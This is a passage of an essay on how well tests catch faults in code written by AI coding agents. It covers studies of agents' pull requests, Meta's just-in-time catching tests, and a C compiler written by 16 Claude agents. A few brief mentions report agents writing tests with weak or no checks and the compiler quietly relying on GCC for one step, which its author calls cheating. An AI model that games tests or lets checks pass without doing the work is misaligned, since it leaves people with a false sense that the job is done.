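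By contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* found that 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. The researchers searched for later fixes to the same files, then had a model judge whether each fix corrected the original change. People who rechecked a sample of the model's positive verdicts agreed with 90% of them. In projects with merged pull requests from both agents and people, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39.

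These studies can disagree because they count different things. Codex had the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's data and the highest rate of confirmed fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?*, although both studies drew on AIDev. A project that finds a fault in a recent change may well patch it rather than revert it. I would not rank agents against people on either measure alone, but confirmed fixes are the better evidence of faults that got past a project's checks.

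### Why projects turn agents' pull requests down

Public records also include changes that tests stopped before a merge. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents. Projects merged 71.48% of them, and the researchers worked out why 600 of the rejected ones had failed.

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviewed it | 228 |
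| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed the build or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Incorrect solution | 19 |
| Incomplete solution | 15 |
| Other reasons | 35 |
| No longer available | 38 |

Failed checks rank third among the reasons for rejection and account for three-quarters of the rejections that concern the code itself. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. But these checks include builds and style rules as well as tests, and the counts don't show how many failures were false alarms.

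A rejected pull request is weak evidence that the agent made a mistake. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests that had at least one human comment and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as a newer version of the same change, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of rejected bug fixes, attributes 21 cases to failed checks and 23 to problems with the agent's service, such as a crash or no response.

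### Faults that any test would have found

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, looked for faults in code that projects had already accepted. They collected 302,579 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub projects and checked the files before and after each commit with static analysis, which inspects code without running it. The tools reported 484,366 new issues in 9.1% of the commits. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain, 6.0% were errors that could make the program fail, and 4.7% were possible security problems.

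Only about one commit in 200 contained an error, but more than four-fifths of the errors (23,856 of 28,931) were references to something the program never defines. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that passes a value named `cache`, which did not exist. Python reports an error as soon as it reaches such a line, so a test that merely ran the function would have failed, even without an assertion. The mistake stayed in the project for 42 days.

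The most common code smell, catching errors of every kind, can undo that protection. The tools flagged 41,374 instances, and in some of them the code ignores the error and continues, so a test that relies on a crash to reveal the fault would pass.

At the end of the study, 22.7% of the issues that the researchers could track were still in the projects. The assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but added more errors and security problems than they removed. Two of the researchers checked 99 reported issues by hand and found that about 86% were real. The study has no comparison group of human commits, so it shows that AI-written code contains these issues but not whether it contains more of them than human-written code.

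### Different tasks and unseen faults

People choose which work to give to agents, and those choices can create or hide a difference between agents' results and people's. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers files that configure servers and networks. In its largest group of agent pull requests, the merge rate was 8.5 points above the human rate, but within the same projects it was 4.0 points below. The two comparisons differ because agents were more active in projects that merge almost everything. Pull requests in that group were also larger, with a median of 302 changed lines compared with 71 for people's, while in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) agents' pull requests were smaller than people's.

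Comparing agents and people within one project, as Milanese and colleagues recommend, removes differences between projects but not differences in the tasks each group gets. A maintainer may give the agent the easy fixes or the hard ones, and only assigning tasks at random would rule out this bias. The changes counted as human may also include generated code, because these studies recognise an agent by its account name or by traces in the commit, and a developer can paste in generated code without leaving any traces.

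Reverts and follow-up fixes also count only the faults that somebody noticed, usually within a few weeks, so a wrong shipping charge that no customer complains about never appears. This can make careful projects look worse, because a good test suite exposes old faults and leads to more recorded fixes. AI agents may leave more faults unrecorded. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of their changes to test files, and a fault that such tests miss goes unrecorded until a person runs into it.

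## Tests in use at Meta and in large projects built by agents

Charoosaei and colleagues proposed that when a generated test fails, the tool should report the failure instead of repairing or deleting the test. Meta has run a system like this since September 2025 on a codebase of hundreds of millions of lines. The system grew out of an earlier tool that writes ordinary regression tests.

### Tests built from mutants

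The earlier tool, ACH, writes hardening tests. It has a language model plant a fault related to a particular concern, creating a "mutant" of the code, then write a test that passes on the real code and fails on the mutant. Companies had found mutation testing hard to use. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) attributes this to the huge number of mutants that ordinary tools produce, many of them unlike real mistakes.

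Harman and colleagues say that before an engineer sees a test, ACH can guarantee that it builds, passes consistently on the current code, and catches a planted fault that no existing test catches. ACH also reports any coverage the test adds but doesn't aim for it, because about half of the tests that catch a planted fault add none. Even so, engineers who thought a test was irrelevant were more likely to accept it if it covered new lines.

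Because ACH keeps only tests that pass on the current code, it falls into the Regression Only Trap. Meta's engineers therefore searched the tests it discarded for ones that revealed bugs. Becker and colleagues report that of 13,001 such tests, only 29 (0.2%) failed on a proposed change and passed on the version before it. Most of the others were presumably bad tests. Meta stopped searching the discarded tests in November 2025 and concentrated on tests that are meant to fail.

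### From a proposed change to a failing test

The system runs overnight on spare computing capacity. A risk model trained on past changes picks out the most dangerous changes from the previous day, and the system takes each one through six steps:

1. A language model reads the change with its title and summary, and infers what the author wanted to do.
2. It lists the ways in which an attempt to do that could go wrong.
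3. For each risk, it puts the corresponding fault into the old version of the program, which makes a mutant.
4. It writes a test that passes on the old version and fails on the mutant.
5. The system runs the test on the proposed change.
6. If the test fails there, automatic checks estimate whether the failure points to a real fault, and a person decides whether to contact the author.

Suppose the shop's loyalty edit went through this process. The edit is meant to give members free shipping, and one risk is that it changes the free-shipping limit for everyone else. The mutant could be the original function with `>` in place of `>=`. A test that expects an order of exactly 50 to ship free passes on the original function, kills the mutant, and fails on the loyalty edit with "5 != 0". The same test would also catch a mistake that differs from the planted one, such as typing 60 instead of 50 as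 the limit.

Meta also uses a simpler method called "dodgy diff" ("diff" is Meta's word for a proposed change). It skips the first three steps and treats the change itself as the mutant, so the model only has to find a test that passes on the old version and fails on the new one.

Either way, the result is a weak catch, a test that passes on the old version and fails on the change. A weak catch is also a strong catch if it fails because the change contains a fault. If the shop had meant to charge for orders of exactly 50, the same test would be only a weak catch. Both methods look only for regressions, so neither would detect it if the new code charged loyalty members by mistake.

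An overnight run is usually fast enough when people review the code. Harman and colleagues put the typical wait for a first human review at about eight hours, and a test only has to be ready before then. A project that merges agents' changes within minutes would have to delay merging until the tests finish or run them much faster.

### How many changes the tests flagged

Over ten days in November 2025, Becker and colleagues compared the two methods with Meta's hardening-test generators, which worked from the old version of the code without access to the change. The comparison covers 22,126 tests, including the discarded ones.

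| Source of the tests | Tests | Weak catches | Changes with at least one weak catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded by ACH | 13,001 | 29 (0.2%) | not counted |
| Hardening, any passing test | 4,499 | 89 (2.0%) | 43 of 1,185 (3.6%) |
| Hardening, must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 (about 1%) | not counted |
| Hardening, must kill a mutant (ACH) | 754 | 6 (0.8%) | 5 of 322 (1.6%) |
| Change treated as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 (2.5%) | 26 of 654 (4.0%) |
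| Purpose and risks inferred | 811 | 52 (6.4%) | 49 of 617 (7.9%) |

A hardening test that had to add coverage or kill a mutant had about a 1% chance of failing on the change. Most such failures are false alarms, so the false-alarm rate is close to the 1% assumed for the shop. A typical test in a large suite would probably fail less often, because the hardening tests covered code that was about to change.

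The two methods that read the change produced about four times as many weak catches per test. InfoQ's *Meta Reports 4x Higher Bug Detection with Just-in-Time Testing* (2026) presents this as a fourfold improvement in finding bugs, but a weak catch may not be a bug.

The advantage is also smaller when counted in changes. From the same pool, the simplest hardening method flagged 43 changes and the best new method flagged 49. Inferring the purpose of a change mainly saved work, since the new method needed 811 tests instead of 4,499 and left 52 failures to sort through instead of 89.

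### Sorting real faults from false alarms

Most changes contain no fault, so nearly all weak catches are false alarms. In October and November 2025, Meta's engineers reviewed 600 weak catches by hand and recorded the common traits of the real catches and of the false alarms. Many false alarms came from tests that used a badly built mock, required items to appear in a particular order, or counted how often one function called another.

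The suspicious failures showed a change in behaviour that the edit didn't explain. For example, a value might switch from true to false although nobody had touched the line that computes it, or a list might become empty. Any change in behaviour is suspicious if the author only meant to reorganise the code or delete unused parts.

The engineers wrote these patterns into a rule-based checker. Several language models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, also read the test, the failure, the change and its inferred purpose, and rated how likely the failure was to indicate a real fault. This reduced the number of failures people had to review by about 70%. The models were right more than 98% of the time when they dismissed a failure, but Becker and colleagues point out that dismissing every failure would have scored about as well. They believe the filter missed no real faults.

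Becker and colleagues also compared the ratings for changes that engineers later accepted with those for changes they rejected or dropped. For the simpler method, both the models and the rules flagged likely faults more often in the rejected group. For the method that infers the purpose, that difference was not statistically significant. The rules and the models also agreed only slightly. The researchers think the two detect different things, but one of them may instead add little.

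### Forty-one messages to engineers

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team sent 41 engineers a chat message about a weak catch, describing the change in behaviour without showing the test. In the shop example, the message might read: "A non-member's order of exactly 50 dollars used to ship free and now costs 5 dollars to ship. Is that expected?"

Eight of the 41 were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures in the live system. Engineers added protective code for two of the others and abandoned their changes in the last two cases.

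Precision was 19.5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 34%. Harman and colleagues had proposed a minimum of 80%. Meta can tolerate the lower figure because engineers dismissed each false alarm in a few minutes at most. At five minutes each, the 33 false alarms would have taken less than three hours. That estimate excludes the much longer time the team spent going through the 600 failures.

The time an engineer spends on a false alarm also depends on what they have to judge. They can quickly say whether a value should have changed from true to false, but may need far longer to decide whether some items in a large data structure should have moved. Meta's rules therefore favour failures that are easy to dismiss, which lowers h in the formula for the value of a test.

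Four of the eight faults were serious. Becker and colleagues would expect only 5% to 20% of ordinary bugs to be serious, so the higher proportion suggests that concentrating on risky changes helps. But if the usual rate is 20%, four or more out of eight would be serious by chance about 6% of the time.

These results don't show what share of faults the system catches, because nobody counted the faults in changes that produced no weak catch or that the risk model left out. Becker and colleagues say the method takes a lot of computing, but they give no figure per catch. They can't say how many of the eight faults a reviewer or another test would have found before release, so we don't know d, the chance that only this test would catch the fault.

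### Tests that nobody keeps

Someone who writes a permanent test has to guess what later changes might break. According to Meta (2026), this is why many tests never catch anything, or fail when nothing is wrong. A just-in-time test is written for a single change that already exists. It never joins the codebase, so nobody has to review it or update it when the shop raises its limit to 60 dollars, and stale tests can't build up.

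But each new change needs new tests, so N in the formula is 1, and a single change has to cover the whole cost of writing the test. With the shop's figures, a test that runs once loses 75 cents if it costs $1 to write. It earns 23 cents if it costs two cents, about what the most expensive agent spent per test on *TestSuiteBench*. Meta also pays for the mutants, the test runs and the models that judge the failures, so it makes sense to choose risky changes, where p and L are higher.

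Throwing the tests away also means losing a lasting record of what the program should do. The shop's test at exactly 50 dollars records a policy and runs on every change. A just-in-time system has to generate a test for that case again each time, and it may miss it.

The expected values also come from the version just before the change, so some tests may pass only if the code keeps a fault from that version. Coding agents are at a disadvantage too, because they can't run tests that don't exist yet, and on BOBA-Bench they did better when the project had older tests.

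Meta doesn't rely only on throwaway tests, and its system produces many tests that it could keep. In one month, the two methods wrote 8,797 tests, of which 7,987 passed on the proposed change. Becker and colleagues suggest keeping the useful ones as hardening tests. These should be safer than the generated tests that Charoosaei and colleagues studied, because they also pass on the old version, so they can't enforce a fault that the change has just introduced. They could still enforce an older fault, and somebody would have to maintain them.

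### Meta's checks as the volume of code grows

*Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the catching tests were part of Meta's regular infrastructure by October 2026. It describes the same two methods, with model judges and human review still in place. It argues that the tests have an advantage over AI code review because a failing test demonstrates a specific difference in behaviour, while a reviewing model gives an opinion. That advantage matters because the models on BOBA-Bench reviewed code barely better than chance, although somebody still has to decide whether the difference a test finds is a mistake.

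*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that lines of code per change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes that received a timely review fell. A system called RADAR now scores each change for risk, applies fixed checks and a model review, and merges the low-risk changes that qualify. It has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000.

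Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. However, RADAR is designed to select low-risk changes, so their revert and incident rates should be lower even if the automated review catches nothing.

Internal figures from Meta suggest that faults still reach users. *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises numbers from a Reuters investigation published in August 2026. Within a year, changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose by 220%, while changes that reached users as new or improved features rose by 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose by 40%, and employees spent 70% more time fixing them, or about a fifth more time per incident.

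Incidents per change would have fallen if the first and third figures covered the same work, but it isn't clear that they do. Meta was also introducing its catching tests and automated review during this period, so we can't tell how much worse the figures would have been without them.

### Spotify, Uber and Datadog

Other companies have reported on how they test the extra code, though with less detail about the faults. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) describes how Spotify reviewed its quality controls after the number of merged changes more than doubled. The company changed its testing, its monitoring and its capacity to roll back a release. Undoing a bad release quickly lowers L, the loss from a fault that escapes, so it can partly make up for missing tests.

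Uber uses agents to remove old feature flags from its code, according to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026). Feature flags are switches that let a company turn a feature on or off without releasing a new version. If the shop had put its loyalty scheme behind a flag and kept the scheme for good, the flag and the old pricing code would no longer be needed. Uber's system has removed more than 16,000 flags and over a million lines of code.

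Existing tests are a good check on the removal of dead flags because it should leave the program's behaviour unchanged. But tests of the deleted path have to be removed too, so someone has to decide whether a test fails because it is out of date or because the change is wrong. At Uber, agents fix CI failures, a separate system validates the change, and the team that owns the code reviews it. The totals show how much code Uber removed, but not how often a removal broke something.

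Datadog, a software monitoring company, has published a testing library for coding agents. Keles (2026), in *Ephyra*, reports that the library found 535 previously unknown bugs in 26 systems. It uses property-based testing, in which the programmer states a rule that should hold for every input and the tool generates inputs to try to break it. Property-based testing is a form of randomised testing, which Luu found agents rarely do well without guidance.

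Whether the tool finds a fault depends on the rule as well as the number of inputs. For the shop, one reasonable rule is that a larger order never costs more to ship. The faulty loyalty edit satisfies this rule, because shipping still drops from 5 dollars to nothing as orders grow. A better rule is that non-members pay the same as under the old version. That rule exposes the fault only if the tool tries a total of exactly 50 dollars. With 100 random whole-dollar totals between 0 and 100, the chance of including 50 is about 63%.

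Datadog's 535 bugs are good evidence that this kind of testing finds faults earlier checks missed. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other bugs the 26 systems contain.

### A C compiler written by 16 agents

At Meta, much of the effort goes into deciding whether a change in behaviour is a mistake. Some projects avoid most of this work because a trusted program already produces the right answer.

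*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project from early 2026 in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it in Rust, without internet access, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. The project cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three families of processors.

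No agent coordinated the others. Each one claimed a task by writing a small file, worked on its own copy of the code, merged its changes and then started again in a new session with no memory of the last. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and feedback that the agents used to judge their progress. He warns that these tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

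The new compiler was first checked against existing test suites for C compilers and open-source programs that it had to build. While many tests were failing, each agent could pick a different one to fix. After about 99% passed, the agents moved on to compiling small projects such as the database SQLite.

Near the end, the agents began to break existing features frequently when they added new ones. Carlini then set up continuous integration with stricter rules, so that new commits could not break working code. The project already had good test suites, but they were not enough until a rule blocked changes that failed them.

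Carlini also changed how the tests reported results. Agents read everything a test prints, so the tests now printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file, with each error and its reason on one line that an agent could search for. Agents also don't notice time passing and would spend hours running tests, so Carlini added a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same for each one, so an agent could recognise a regression.

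The fast mode saves time but is more likely to miss regressions. If only one test reveals a regression, the agent that caused it has a one in ten chance of running that test in a 10% sample. Another agent may find the problem later without knowing which change caused it.

### Using GCC to find the faulty file

The agents got stuck when they tried to build the kernel, the core of Linux. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures, but building the kernel is one large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work.

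Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a test oracle. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in that selection. If it failed, the program could recompile some of the selected files with GCC and try again.

If the agents' compiler gets one of 64 files wrong, switching half of the suspect files to GCC and rebuilding shows which half contains the fault, and six rounds of this are enough to find it. This let different agents work on faults in different files. Some faults appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, so the search also had to look for pairs.

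Fault-enforcing tests were unlikely here, because the expected behaviour came from GCC and not from the code under test.

### What the compiler's tests missed

The finished compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from the GCC project. It still can't replace GCC, because some projects don't build with it and the programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. A test that checks only a program's output can't detect that the program is slow.

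The compiler also relies on GCC in places. On one family of processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage must fit within 32 kilobytes. The compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this step. Carlini discloses this and calls it cheating, but the compiler would still pass a test that checked only whether Linux starts.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking older ones. A strict test suite can reject a bad change, but the agent may still be unable to write a good one. How often changes break older code probably depends partly on the model, since Opus 4.7 broke existing tests much less often than Opus 4.6 on TensorBench.

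Carlini considers the Rust code reasonable in quality but well below what an expert would write. Willison (2026) summarises an outside review by Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project. Lattner was generally impressed, but concluded that design and maintenance matter more as AI automates the writing of code. Compiler test suites do not measure the quality of a program's design or how easy it is to maintain.

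Carlini, a former penetration tester who looked for security holes in companies' products, is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never checked themselves. Carlini writes that when an agent works alone, it is easy to see the tests pass and assume the job is done. The compiler is only one project, and Carlini works for the company that makes the model, but Carlini reports the compiler's failures in unusual detail.

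### When there is no existing answer

Lattner also expects agents to take over much of the rewriting and translating of existing software. An oracle already exists for this work, as it did for the compiler. If the shop moved its shipping function from Python to another language, it could run both versions on thousands of order totals and compare the results. Scorch's developers similarly check its calculations against PyTorch's.

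The comparison can only show that the new version matches the old one, including its faults. A rewrite has to match the old program only where its users want that, so somebody has to decide which differences are improvements, much as Meta's engineers do when they receive a message about a changed behaviour.

New software has no earlier version to supply expected values, so the first expected price for a loyalty member, for example, has to come from the shop's policy. On *TestSuiteBench*, agents struggled to write thorough tests even from a detailed specification.
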